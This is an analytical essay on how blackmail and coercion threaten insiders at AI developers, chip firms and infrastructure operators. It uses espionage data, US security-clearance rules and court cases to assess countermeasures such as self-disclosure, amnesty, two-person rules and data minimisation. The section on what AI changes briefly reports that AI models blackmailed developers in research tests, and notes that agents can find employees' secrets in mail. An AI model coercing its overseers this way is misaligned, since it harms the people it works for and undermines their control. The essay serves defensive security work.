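# Reducing the blackmail exposure of people who control AI systems and infrastructure

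## How blackmail gives power over a person with access

Blackmail is a threat to reveal something about a person unless that person does what the blackmailer wants. In ordinary crime, the blackmailer usually demands money. If the target has access to something valuable, the blackmailer can instead demand a copied file, a signed approval or a password, so blackmail of such people is a security problem for their employers and sometimes for their country. Governments have dealt with it among soldiers, officials and intelligence officers since at least the early Cold War.

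The people who build and run AI systems now hold access of comparable value. A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some engineers at an AI developer can read the weights. Other staff decide whether a new model is safe enough to deploy. Executives of chip companies control who receives the processors that models run on. Operators of power grids and data centres can shut systems down, and the maintainers of shared software, some of them volunteers, can alter code that many companies install without reading it. All these people are insiders, meaning people with authorised access who could misuse it, willingly or under pressure.

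Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, use "insider" more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. By this definition, someone who resists a threat never becomes an insider. They distinguish insiders who act on their own account from those whom an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces. They judge that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. They add that most known insiders turned only after joining the organisation, so a check at hiring comes too early to catch them.

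Foreign states and organised criminals are the most obvious potential blackmailers. AI companies have begun hiring former intelligence officers to protect themselves against espionage, according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times of November 2026 that followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive amid reports about his private life. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who now works for the consultancy Control Risks, told Reuters that companies want these officers partly to spot attempts to blackmail or coerce people, including executives. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells applicants in a job advertisement that few organisations attract more interest from state hackers and skilled criminals. AI agents are newer potential blackmailers. These are AI systems that not only answer questions but also use tools to take actions, such as reading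 mail or running code. An agent with access to a company's mail may come across employees' secrets during its ordinary work.

Coercion is pressure by any threat, including violence or harm to relatives, and blackmail is coercion that uses a secret. An audience is a person or group the target keeps the secret from, such as an employer, a spouse, the police or the public. Leverage is the harm the target expects after refusing, which makes the threat effective. A person's blackmail exposure is the degree to which someone could make them misuse their access by threatening to reveal something about them.

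Four measures might reduce that exposure. People can tell an audience the secret themselves (self-disclosure), so that threatening to reveal it to that audience no longer works. An employer or a government can take the other three. It can open an amnesty channel, where people can report blackmail, or the conduct behind it, with a stated limit on the punishment. It can require two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action (a two-person rule) or, more generally, require approval from any k of n authorised people (k-of-n approval). It can also collect, read and keep only the data that a task needs (data minimisation), which for AI agents means limiting the mail and files they may read.

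### Where leverage comes from

A secret gives a blackmailer leverage only if someone who does not know it would react badly to learning it. That leverage can weaken as attitudes change, even if the secret stays the same. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. She names the threat to reveal a person's homosexuality as one of the two most common pressures that had been used to coerce people into spying. She attributes the decline of this threat partly to the growing legal and social acceptance of homosexuality in the United States. Conversely, an employer who dismisses people for certain private conduct creates leverage over every employee who hides that conduct.

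Threats to relatives can work even when there is no secret to expose and no one to expose it to. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) describes the case of Svetlana Tumanova, whom the KGB forced to cooperate by threatening her family in the Soviet Union. Disclosing information about herself would not have made her family safer. The pressure can also come as a favour, as when Hungarian intelligence offered to make life easier for Janos Szmolka's mother, who lived in Hungary. Herbig and Wiskoff call this implied blackmail, but coercion is the better word because no secret was involved. Szmolka worked as a double agent for the FBI, which is roughly the outcome a reporting channel is meant to produce.

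Debt can give an outsider a hold over someone even when everybody knows about it, because the debtor needs the money. Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk in London, was chronically in debt when a Soviet agent offered him £250 in 1958. He spied for five years and received a life sentence. Herbig and Wiskoff had financial details for 64 of the 84 spies whose main motive was money, and half of those 64 cases involved debt. Most of these people were not strictly coerced, because an offer of cash is not a threat. But a debt hidden from an employer can also be used for blackmail. Disclosing it to the employer removes that threat, though the person still owes the money.

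The blackmailer creates the last source of leverage by getting the target to comply. The compliance is itself a secret, and often a worse one than the original. Herbig and Wiskoff report that foreign intelligence services want new spies to take money as early as possible, including those who profess not to care about it, because people come to depend on the income. The payment also leaves the new spy with a crime to hide. A person who has taken one small step under pressure therefore needs a way back that covers that step as well as the original secret.

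### A model of the target's choice

Someone who receives a blackmail threat can comply, refuse or report it to the employer. A simple model compares the expected cost of each. Let D be the harm of exposure, summed over all audiences. Let e be the chance that exposure happens, which depends on what the target does. K is the cost of complying, including guilt and the risk of getting caught, and R is the employer's reaction to a report, which might be anything from a note on file to dismissal. Then:

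- complying costs K + e(comply) × D
- refusing costs e(refuse) × D
- reporting costs R + e(refuse) × (D − the employer's share of D)

The last line omits the employer's share because the employer has already learned the secret from the report, and R includes its response. The chance of exposure after complying is above zero because blackmailers break promises and secrets leak.

As a hypothetical example, suppose D is 100, with the employer accounting for 60 and the family and the public for the other 40. Let e(refuse) be 0.7, e(comply) 0.2, K 30 and R 60.

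| Situation | Complying | Refusing | Reporting | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 50 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88 | Comply |
| Amnesty cuts R to 10 | 50 | 70 | 10 + 0.7 × 40 = 38 | Report |
| Earlier disclosure, employer's share 60 | 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 38 | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | R + 28 | Refuse |
| Earlier disclosure, employer's share 20 | 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 46 | 0.7 × 80 = 56 | R + 56 | Comply |

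In the unprotected case, the leverage is 70, and the person loses 20 less by complying than by taking the best alternative. Reporting is the worst option because of the employer's policy. R equals the employer's share of D, so someone who comes forward faces the same reaction from the employer as someone the blackmailer exposes, but with certainty instead of a 0.7 probability. R is the easiest term in the model to change because the employer sets it.

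An amnesty lowers R, but in this example reporting beats complying only if R falls below 22. Halving the punishment to 30 leaves reporting at 58, so the target still complies. The target also has to believe the promise. If the employer promises an R of 10 but the target thinks it might apply the full 60, reporting beats complying only when the target puts the chance of the promise being kept above about three in four.

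Earlier self-disclosure lowers D, but whether it lowers D enough depends on whose reaction would harm the target. Refusing leaves the target better off than complying whenever D is less than K divided by the difference between the two chances of exposure, here 30 / 0.5 = 60. Telling the employer therefore protects the target only if the employer accounts for more than 40 of the 100. If the employer's share is 20, most of the harm would come from a spouse or the public finding out, and telling the employer does not reduce it. Even if reporting the threat did the target no harm (R = 0), the target's expected loss would be 56, against 46 for complying, unless the employer or the police could also make exposure less likely. The table treats the harm from the earlier disclosure as already incurred, but an employee deciding whether to disclose before any threat has arrived still faces that harm,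 which is what makes the decision difficult.

A two-person rule can raise both K and e(comply). The target can no longer deliver alone and must deceive or recruit a colleague, which is unpleasant and risky. If that pushes K above 50, refusing becomes the better choice. The target may also fail to deliver, in which case complying is less likely to keep the blackmailer silent, and refusing is also better once e(comply) passes 0.4. Data minimisation lowers e(refuse), because a blackmailer who never obtained the material has little to expose. In this example, refusing is better if e(refuse) falls below 0.5. Very often, though, data minimisation helps before the model applies, by preventing anyone from making the threat.

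K also depends on how many demands the target expects. A target who expects only one sets K at 30. One who expects three such demands sets it at 90, and the expected loss is then 110 for complying and 70 for refusing. Each act of compliance also adds to D. If the first raises D from 100 to 150, the expected loss at the second demand is 60 for complying and 105 for refusing, so the gap in favour of complying has grown from 20 to 45. A staff briefing that explains both points is a cheap protection, but staff need it before anyone threatens them.

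The same calculation applies to fabricated material, with the addition of the chance that an audience will believe it. A forged recording that would do 100 of harm if everyone believed it does an expected 50 if half the audience would. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is still 60, so the target refuses when belief is below 0.6 and complies when it is above. Self-disclosure doesn't help because there is nothing true to disclose beforehand. Reporting should do an innocent person little harm, since they have done nothing to punish, but only if the employer can check the material and is willing to suspend judgement while it does. An employer that suspends people on sight of a video raises R for the innocent and the guilty alike. As audiences get used to forgeries, they may also doubt genuine material, which makes true secrets somewhat less effective for blackmail.

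People under threat do not calculate, and fear probably makes them overestimate both the chance of exposure and their employer's anger. The model is still useful for seeing which term a measure changes, and when a measure that sounds protective will not change the person's choice.

### How often coercion appears among known spies

Most of the available figures come from espionage cases. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department institute, keeps a database of Americans who spied. Herbig's 209 cases run from 1947 to 2015. They include people who were convicted, as well as people against whom there was clear evidence but who defected, died, received immunity or quietly left their posts. She groups the cases by when the spying began. Coders used published accounts such as press reports and biographies to record every motive they found for each person,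 and marked one as the main motive if there were several. Coercion here means pressure from someone else, such as blackmail.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) | All 209 | Present at any strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 | 136 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 | 65 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 59 |
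| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 | 40 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The two right-hand columns add up Herbig's figures for the three periods. Divided loyalties covers ideology as well as attachment to another country, disgruntlement is mostly grievance at work, and ingratiation is the wish to please someone. Coercion was the main motive for 5 of the 209 people, about 2%, and played some part for 11, about 5%. Money was the main motive for nearly half. Coercion is a distant fifth in these American cases, behind grievance and the wish to please, yet it is one of the four headings in the best-known summary of why people spy, the acronym MICE (money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego). *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the acronym to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected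 in 1979.

Herbig and Wiskoff give some detail on those who were coerced among the 150 cases known by 2001. Four were blackmailed, and one was Tumanova. Most of the coercion cases date from the 1950s and 1960s, and the latest is from 1978. Herbig attributes the decline in coercion to the changed position of homosexuals and to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which had kept relatives in Eastern Europe within reach of Soviet-bloc services. The second explanation fits the dates only partly, because coercion was already not the main motive for any of the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s, nearly all of whom started before the Berlin Wall fell.

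Most known American spies volunteered, so nobody needed to coerce them. In the 2002 study, coercion was a motive for none of the 94 volunteers but for 7 of the 32 spies whom a foreign intelligence service recruited, and it was the only motive for 4 of those 7. The rate among recruits, more than a fifth, is a better guide than the rate among all spies to what a person might face when a hostile service approaches them. But it rests on a small number of cases from a particular time. Thirty of the 32 recruits spied for the Soviet bloc, whose governments had unusual power over people's families.

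Even these counts are probably low. The database omits people who refused or reported a threat, because they committed no espionage, so it can't be used to work out how often blackmail succeeds. It also includes only spies who were discovered, and volunteers are probably overrepresented among them because they often give themselves away when they look for a buyer. The authorities intercepted 38% of volunteers before they had passed anything, but only one of the 32 recruits. Herbig and Wiskoff add that some cases remain classified and that the government has often declined to prosecute others in order to keep information out of open court. A defendant who was blackmailed over an embarrassing secret also has a reason to keep it out of the published accounts that the coders used.

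The count also depends on how each case is classified. Ronald Humphrey, an employee of the US Information Agency, passed documents that reached North Vietnam in 1975 while he was trying to get his common-law wife and her four children out of the country. Herbig and Wiskoff cite him in one chapter as an American whose foreign ties made him vulnerable to coercion and in another as an example of ingratiation. With 5 cases in the main column, reclassifying one changes the total by a fifth. Some of the error inflates the count of coercion, since an accused spy who claims duress is asking for leniency, and Herbig observes that spies tend to see their own motives generously once caught. The Americans in the database also came largely from a workforce that the government had vetted, under rules that have covered susceptibility to blackmail since 1953, so a low count among them does not show that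 the count would be low among people who were never screened for it.

Still, coercion would have to be very heavily undercounted to be as common a motive as money. Eliminating blackmail exposure among staff would not have prevented most of the cases in Herbig's table. This favours measures that work whatever the motive, such as a two-person rule, which obstructs a clerk who wants money as much as one who is frightened. The case for self-disclosure and amnesty rests on a smaller group. That group may be dangerous, since 31 of the 32 people whom a foreign service recruited passed information, compared with 62% of volunteers.

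### What AI changes

AI makes some of this easier for the blackmailer. Searching a stolen mailbox for compromising material used to take a person many hours. A language model can now do it for little money, so junior engineers and volunteer maintainers can no longer count on being too obscure to target. Forged images, voices and documents have also become easy to produce, so even people with no secret can be threatened. The AI system may also make the threat itself. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, lists blackmail of developers and deployers among the behaviours researchers have observed in AI models in research settings. It cautions that such behaviour in a controlled adversarial test does not necessarily carry over to deployment. Much of its case rests on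 the models' access, which is easier to establish than their intent. AI models now run on classified US military networks, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users. For the target, a threat from an AI agent works through the same D and the same audiences as a threat from a person. The employer is better placed against an AI agent than against a foreign intelligence service, because it decides what the agent can read and whom it can write to.

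## Disclosure in security clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. In the United States, soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors need one before they handle such information. To get one, they have to tell the government about their debts, arrests, drug use and foreign relatives, and sometimes about their sex lives. One stated reason for asking is to protect against blackmail. Once the government knows a secret and has decided to accept it, nobody can blackmail the person by threatening to reveal it to the government.

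Two directives issued by the Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, govern most disclosure in security clearances. Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 4, *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, took effect on 8 June 2017 and sets the criteria for granting or refusing a clearance. SEAD 3, *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information*, followed four days later and lists what clearance holders must report. Both still appear to be in force. A Defense Department judge applied the SEAD 4 criteria in August 2025, and SEAD 3 was still listed as the reporting rule on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* in August 2026.

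### A case from questionnaire to decision

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) decides disputed clearances for employees of defence contractors and publishes its decisions without the applicants' names. Hyams (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01134*, ruled on the clearance of a scientist whose affair lasted about 30 days in September 2002. Nobody else in his life knew, including his wife.

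The scientist submitted his questionnaire on 17 October 2023. The standard form, the SF-86, does not cover everything a blackmailer could use. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer writing for the news site ClearanceJobs, explains that applicants need not list an affair unless it produced a child or involved a foreign national or a shared home. Investigators often find out anyway, from a reference or the applicant. The scientist told the investigator himself, at an interview on 2 April 2024. The investigator wrote in a summary that the scientist did not want his wife to know and that someone could use the affair to blackmail him. In September the scientist confirmed that the summary was accurate.

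On 2 October 2024 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations, sent the scientist a statement of reasons, the document that tells an applicant why the government may refuse a clearance. It cited the affair and, separately, his wife's ignorance of it. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) entitles a contractor's employee at this stage to reply, have a hearing, cross-examine witnesses and be told how to appeal. The scientist admitted the allegations and asked for a decision on the written record, without a hearing.

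The government's lawyer argued that the secrecy itself made the applicant vulnerable. In August 2025 Judge Ross Hyams reopened the record, over the lawyer's objection, to ask by email whether the woman was a US national and whether the applicant would give up national security information to keep the affair from his wife or anyone else. The applicant answered yes to the first question and no to the second. Hyams granted the clearance on 25 August, 22 months after the questionnaire.

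The second answer is weak evidence, because an applicant who would give way under pressure has every reason to write that he would not. The age of the affair was better evidence. Hyams reasoned that after 23 years it carried no legal or reputational danger, and that the applicant probably wanted only to spare his wife's feelings. He also discounted the line about blackmail in the investigator's summary, because much of that paragraph was standard wording that the applicant had not supplied. The clearance therefore depended on a judgement that the remaining threat was too small to sway the applicant, not on his wife learning the secret.

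The case also shows that candour can hurt an applicant. Nobody else knew of the affair, so the investigator would probably never have found it if the applicant had kept quiet. Because he disclosed it, he spent nearly eleven months answering a case against him. The rules penalise concealment. SEAD 4 provides that refusing to give full and truthful answers will normally lead to an unfavourable decision, and under the Defense Department's directive someone who withholds relevant information can lose an existing clearance and the right to reapply for a year. But those penalties apply only if the government finds out. When only the applicant knows the secret, disclosure depends on the applicant's conscience and belief that honesty will be safe.

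Procedure affects what people expect to happen if they disclose something. Cohen (2000), in *Security Clearances and the Protection of National Security Information*, a legal handbook for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, observed that government employees had far fewer procedural rights in clearance cases than contractors' employees did. People can guess the consequences of disclosure more reliably when they can see the allegations, answer them and appeal than when their employer decides in private.

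### What the guidelines treat as leverage

Each of SEAD 4's thirteen guidelines lists conditions that may count against a person and conditions that may ease the concern. Four of the guidelines cover most sources of leverage.

| Guideline | What raises the concern | What can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct (E) | Conduct, or concealment of it, that "creates a vulnerability to exploitation, manipulation, or duress" | "positive steps to reduce or eliminate vulnerability" |
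| Sexual behaviour (D) | Behaviour that leaves a person "vulnerable to coercion, exploitation, or duress" | The behaviour "no longer serves as a basis for coercion, exploitation, or duress" |
| Foreign influence (B) | Foreign contacts that create "a heightened risk" of pressure | Prompt reporting of "contacts, requests, or threats"; ties unlikely to force a choice between countries |
| Finances (F) | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth, hidden gambling losses | "a good-faith effort to repay overdue creditors or otherwise resolve debts" |

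Telling someone can satisfy the conditions on personal conduct and sexual behaviour, because both concerns can arise from the secrecy itself. Guideline E does not define a "positive step", but the obvious one is to confess to the person being kept in the dark. Disclosure helps much less with foreign relatives and debts, because it neither protects the relatives nor repays the debt. Disclosing foreign relatives does let the government refuse the clearance or watch for an approach. For debts, the conditions in Guideline F involve repayment, counselling or a reasonable dispute over the bill.

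Guideline D treats sexual behaviour as less worrying if it is "strictly private, consensual, and discreet", but a blackmailer could exploit behaviour kept secret from a spouse. Judges have to resolve this tension case by case. Hyams gave the scientist credit for discretion in telling nobody else about the affair and for candour in telling the investigator. This makes sense if the clearance system needs people to be open with the government but not with everyone.

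Disclosure removes leverage, but it does not excuse the conduct. Under the guidelines, adjudicators consider whether an outsider could exploit the facts and what those facts imply about the applicant's judgement and reliability. If an applicant tells the government, his wife and his employer that he drives drunk every weekend, a blackmailer has little left to reveal, but an adjudicator may reasonably refuse him because he still does it. If disclosure guaranteed clearance, adjudicators would have to clear anyone who confessed, whatever they had done.

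Adjudicators have options between acceptance and refusal. Under SEAD 4, they consider whether a clearance holder volunteered the information, answered questions completely, sought help and changed their behaviour. They can approve the person with a warning, or grant an exception with conditions that manage the risk. These options matter for blackmail exposure because they lower the expected penalty for disclosure. An employer who can only ignore a disclosure or dismiss the employee will get fewer disclosures.

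### After the clearance

Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders every few years. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's employment. DCSA's April guidance, *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' employees with clearances. These employees must instead submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of access. According to ExecutiveGov, about 948,000 contractor employees are under continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled.

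Continuous vetting finds an arrest or an unpaid loan much sooner than a check every five or ten years could. It is less useful against blackmail, because many of the secrets that give a blackmailer leverage leave no record. The scientist's affair would have produced no alert. The government still depends on people to report such secrets, and the questionnaire they fill out every five years at least gives them a regular occasion to do so. Industry has also complained, according to ExecutiveGov, that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new positions.

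SEAD 3 adds reporting duties that apply between questionnaires. Everyone it covers must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national that involves exchanging personal information. Casual public contact is exempt. Clearance holders at every level must also report any attempt to obtain legally protected information through blackmail, coercion or milder persuasion. They can lose their clearance if they fail to report. The rules came later for private companies, and DCSA began checking contractors' compliance in March 2022.

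The duty to report contacts may protect people more than the duty to report blackmail. It applies while the relationship is still harmless, when the employee has little to lose by reporting it and the security office can still warn him. Once he is threatened, he has to disclose both the threat and the secret behind it, and if he never reported the relationship, he may also have to explain why.

SEAD 3 also says that a report of attempted blackmail should include the dates, the people involved, the method of contact, any electronic address, the kind of information the blackmailer wanted, and the circumstances. The list doesn't explicitly include the embarrassing material, although "circumstances" could well cover it. A company writing its own form could explicitly separate the details of the threat from the embarrassing material. The security team needs to know quickly who made the threat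 and what they demanded, but it can usually start protecting systems before it knows what the blackmailer threatened to reveal.

However, the duty as worded covers only attempts to obtain classified information or other information that a law specifically protects from disclosure. It does not cover a demand that an official sign an approval, or that an engineer hand over trade secrets with no such legal protection. The rule on foreign contacts would cover these demands if they came from someone working for a foreign intelligence service, but might not if they came from an ordinary criminal. An organisation that adopts this duty should extend it to any threat meant to exploit an employee's access.

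Clearance holders must also report certain behaviour by colleagues, including alcohol abuse, criminal conduct and heavy debt. The U.S. Army's *SEAD 3 reporting requirements aid security, counterintelligence efforts* warns that someone who fails to report facts about a co-worker may face action over their own clearance. This gives the employer a second source of information, but it also means that an employee who wants advice from a friend in the office before approaching security cannot count on the conversation staying private. The Army adds that a report need not lead to anything negative and that seeking care may count in a person's favour. These statements are meant to ease the fear of punishment, which is the problem that amnesty channels address, but they do not guarantee a good outcome.

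### Two decisions on disclosure

In *ISCR Case No. 02-30620* (2004), administrative judge Michael Leonard granted a clearance to a man who had paid a prostitute for sex. He did so because the man had ended the association years before, had done nothing similar since, and had told his wife, family, pastor, friends and co-workers. Leonard concluded that no potential for blackmail remained. The decision predates SEAD 4, but its reasoning would fit SEAD 4's conditions on both sexual behaviour and personal conduct. The man's disclosure was unusually complete. He had told nearly everyone whose opinion he was likely to care about, so a blackmailer would have had hardly anyone left to threaten to tell.

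A 2020 decision, recounted by a later judge of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, had the opposite result. This applicant had also paid for sex and had kept it from a government agency until 2017. He eventually reported it to those with authority over his clearance, but the 2020 judge still found against him on both sexual behaviour and personal conduct. His delay had itself broken security rules, and "more time must pass without actions of security concern" before he could have his clearance back.

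The first man had told more people about his conduct and had stopped years earlier. The second had hidden his conduct from the agency for a time when he had a duty to report it. Because the cases differ in several ways, they cannot show how much weight disclosure carried on its own. They do show that a person's exposure to blackmail and his reliability are separate questions. By 2020 the agency already knew the second man's secret, so nobody could blackmail him by threatening to tell the agency. The judge still refused him, mainly because of what the conduct and the delay in reporting it implied about his reliability.

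Other decisions follow the same pattern. Harvey (2020), in *ISCR Case No. 19-00065*, denied a clearance to a man who had solicited prostitutes five or six times between 2012 and 2014, while he held a clearance. Goldstein (2013), in *ISCR Case No. 12-03913*, ruled against a man who had not reported an affair with a foreign national, whom he was paying $3,000 a month. Telling his wife would have solved only part of the problem, because the foreign tie and the payments would have remained.

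Guideline E also gives credit to people who correct an omission "before being confronted with the facts". This is reasonable, because a confession after discovery is weak evidence of what someone would do the next time. But confrontation does push people to talk. In one case the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals described, an applicant told his employer's lawyer, his security officer and some friends only after he received his statement of reasons in May 2018. He told his wife on 12 June, 25 days after the government had issued the statement. Disclosure this late is poor evidence of character, but once his wife knew, it reduced his exposure to blackmail as much as an earlier confession would have.

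A sensible rule would give the most credit for early disclosure and some for late disclosure. Critics of lenient decisions tend to focus on character. When a judge cleared a man after an affair of about 24 years, a commentator on ClearanceJobs objected strongly, arguing that the man had ended it only because his background investigation was going badly. The commentator may be right about the man's motives, but if the system refused everyone who came forward late, people with old secrets would have no reason to come forward and would remain open to blackmail.

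### Vassall and Alsop

John Vassall went to Moscow in 1954 as a clerk to the British naval attaché. Soviet agents photographed him with other men at a private party and used the pictures to blackmail him into spying. Sex between men was then a crime in both the Soviet Union and England, where Parliament partly decriminalised it in 1967. If Vassall had reported the blackmail to his superiors, he could have expected to lose his job and perhaps face prosecution. In the decision model, reporting would have been certain to bring much of the harm that the blackmailer was threatening. Vassall passed documents in Moscow and later at the Admiralty in London until the police arrested him in September 1962. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

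The law only partly explains Vassall's spying. He took regular payments from the Soviets and lived well beyond a clerk's salary. He also kept spying for about six years after leaving Moscow, when the Soviet police could no longer reach him. By then his espionage was a far worse secret than the first. A tolerant employer would have helped him most at the beginning, before he had handed over anything.

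Joseph Alsop was a well-connected American newspaper columnist. Soviet agents photographed him with a man in Moscow in early 1957 and tried to recruit him. Alsop told the US ambassador, his old friend Charles Bohlen, what had happened. He left the country and wrote an account for the CIA. He did not spy, and he kept his column and his influence for many years.

Alsop's report worked partly because he had no clearance or government job to lose and the official he confided in was a friend. Vassall, a junior clerk, had none of these advantages. The contrast fits the idea that people can refuse blackmail when they expect a tolerable response to reporting it, but the two men differed too much in status for their cases to prove it.

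Alsop remained exposed even after he told the government. His account reached the FBI, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, passed the information to senior members of the Eisenhower administration. Around 1970 someone, presumably the KGB, mailed the photographs to several people in Washington, who did not publish them. Disclosure had removed the threat of being exposed to the government, but the public could still have found out, and the secret was now known to officials whom Alsop had not chosen to tell.

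### The exclusion of gay staff

The US government responded to cases like these by keeping gay people out of government. In 1950 a Senate subcommittee argued that they were easy targets for blackmail. In 1953 President Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10450, which listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for finding an employee a security risk, and agencies dismissed or forced out thousands of people.

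The policy of dismissing gay staff created much of the leverage it was meant to guard against, because it turned a threat to tell the employer into a threat to end a career. Gay staff could stay in government only by hiding their sexuality, so the policy kept those who were best at concealment and left each of them with a secret to protect. It also discouraged them from reporting an approach by a foreign intelligence service, since an honest report would have lost them their jobs.

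Defenders of excluding gay officials had an argument that does not depend on prejudice. If hostile services believe that gay officials are vulnerable, they will approach them more often, whether or not the belief is true. A US federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1990, in *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office*, when it allowed the Defense Department to investigate gay applicants more closely than others. The argument is a reason to warn gay officials and make reporting easy, but a much weaker reason to exclude them, because an approach does harm only when it succeeds, and the exclusion made success more likely.

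The psychologist Gregory Herek reviewed the research the same year in *Gay People and Government Security Clearances*. The government had justified its policy by claiming that gay people were more prone to mental illness, more vulnerable to blackmail and less trustworthy. Herek found no support for treating them as a greater risk than heterosexuals on any of these grounds. He relied on general psychological research because nobody had a sample of blackmail attempts that included the people who refused. This research was enough to undercut a blanket ban, which would have to be justified by evidence about the whole group, but it could not be used to estimate a rate of coercion.

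Agencies changed their practice on sexual orientation before the formal rules changed. In March 1995 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Security Clearances: Consideration of Sexual Orientation in the Clearance Process*. It documented cases up to about 1991 in which people had lost or failed to get clearances because of their sexual orientation. It found that the agencies it examined had since stopped treating orientation itself as a reason to refuse a clearance. Some were still concerned about concealment, on the theory that a person who hides something can be pressured over it.

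In August 1995 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12968, which stated that the government does not discriminate on the basis of sexual orientation in granting access to classified information. Cohen explains that the order also led to the first government-wide eligibility guidelines and the first government-wide appeal procedure for employees. The regulation that followed, as reproduced by the National Security Law Firm, barred officials from denying a clearance because of sexual orientation. SEAD 4 repeats this protection today.

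Britain had changed its policy four years earlier. In July 1991 John Major, the prime minister, told Parliament that homosexuality would no longer automatically bar people from posts that required high-level vetting. He pointed to changing attitudes and to gay people's greater willingness to be open about their lives. Vetters still considered susceptibility to blackmail, for gay and straight candidates alike, but judged it by each person's circumstances. The armed forces kept their own ban until 2000.

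The American espionage cases cannot show whether ending the exclusion reduced blackmail, because coercion had disappeared as a main motive in Herbig's data well before Clinton's order. The better argument for the change is that the old rule gave blackmailers something to threaten people with while adding little to the government's security.

Some of the old problem remains in a milder form. Bigley writes that actively concealing one's sexual orientation can still raise a blackmail concern, and that applicants get into trouble by listing a live-in partner as a roommate. He advises applicants to describe the relationship accurately on the form and tell the investigator that they prefer to keep it private. They can then be truthful with the government without having to come out to anyone else.

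### Audiences outside the government

Disclosing a secret to an employer does not stop a blackmailer from threatening to reveal it to a spouse, a church or the neighbours. In a case that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2018) considered, an applicant had paid his second wife $30,000 in 2004 after she threatened to expose his sexual activities to their neighbours. Adjudicators usually worry about a spouse finding out, but here the spouse made the threat. An earlier judge had revoked his clearance on several grounds, including the payment, heavy drinking and paying for sex more than 50 times. The payment was strong evidence that he might give in to a threat again.

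Clearance holders do not necessarily have to disclose a secret to everyone they know. Harvey (2017), in *ISCR Case No. 16-01436*, considered a man who had divorced in 2014 after a long affair and had not told some of his relatives about the affair. Harvey held that this did not create a vulnerability. An adjudicator needs to consider how much a person would suffer if a particular relative found out, and whether the person would betray their employer to prevent it. Most people would not do so to keep a secret from most of their relatives.

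Cases are harder when the secret could break up a family. Bigley's example is a child whose parentage one partner has hidden from the other. He sees three options: give up the clearance, tell the partner, or fight a probable refusal. All three are unattractive, and the second can hurt people who had no say, including the child. An employer can reasonably ask what an employee is hiding and from whom. Making the employee tell the partner as a condition of work is far more intrusive, and may damage the family more than a blackmailer would. The employer can instead offer confidential counselling, time and a temporary move to less sensitive work, which leaves the decision with the employee.

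Telling an investigator about an undiscovered crime may remove a blackmail threat but also start a prosecution. Bigley advises applicants to consult a lawyer first, and notes that the government's concern about blackmail has no time limit, even when prosecution does. Someone hiding an old crime may therefore be unable to disclose it safely without some protection that the state can give but an ordinary employer cannot.

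### The files as a target

Every disclosure creates a record that someone may steal. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background investigations, announced that intruders had taken investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation. The other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and other people who lived with them, who had made no disclosure of their own. The thieves also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. In a separate theft they copied the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees.

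Forms of this kind list addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and treatment for addiction. Some of the stolen records also included investigators' notes of interviews. If someone had told the government a secret but not his family, the theft gave a hostile party that secret. That party still could not blackmail him by threatening to tell his employer, which already knew. But it could now threaten to tell his family, because his disclosure had put the secret in the stolen file.

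James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015. The Chinese government denied responsibility and later attributed the theft to criminals. Much less is known about what the thieves did with the records. Most public reports are about identifying intelligence officers. In September 2015 *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, because someone could compare the stolen State Department records with lists of embassy staff and see who was missing from the records. In December 2020 *Foreign Policy*, relying on former officials, reported that Chinese intelligence had used stolen data to identify CIA officers travelling in Africa and Europe. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and it is hard to tell which records exposed the officers because there were several large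 thefts of travel and health data in the same period.

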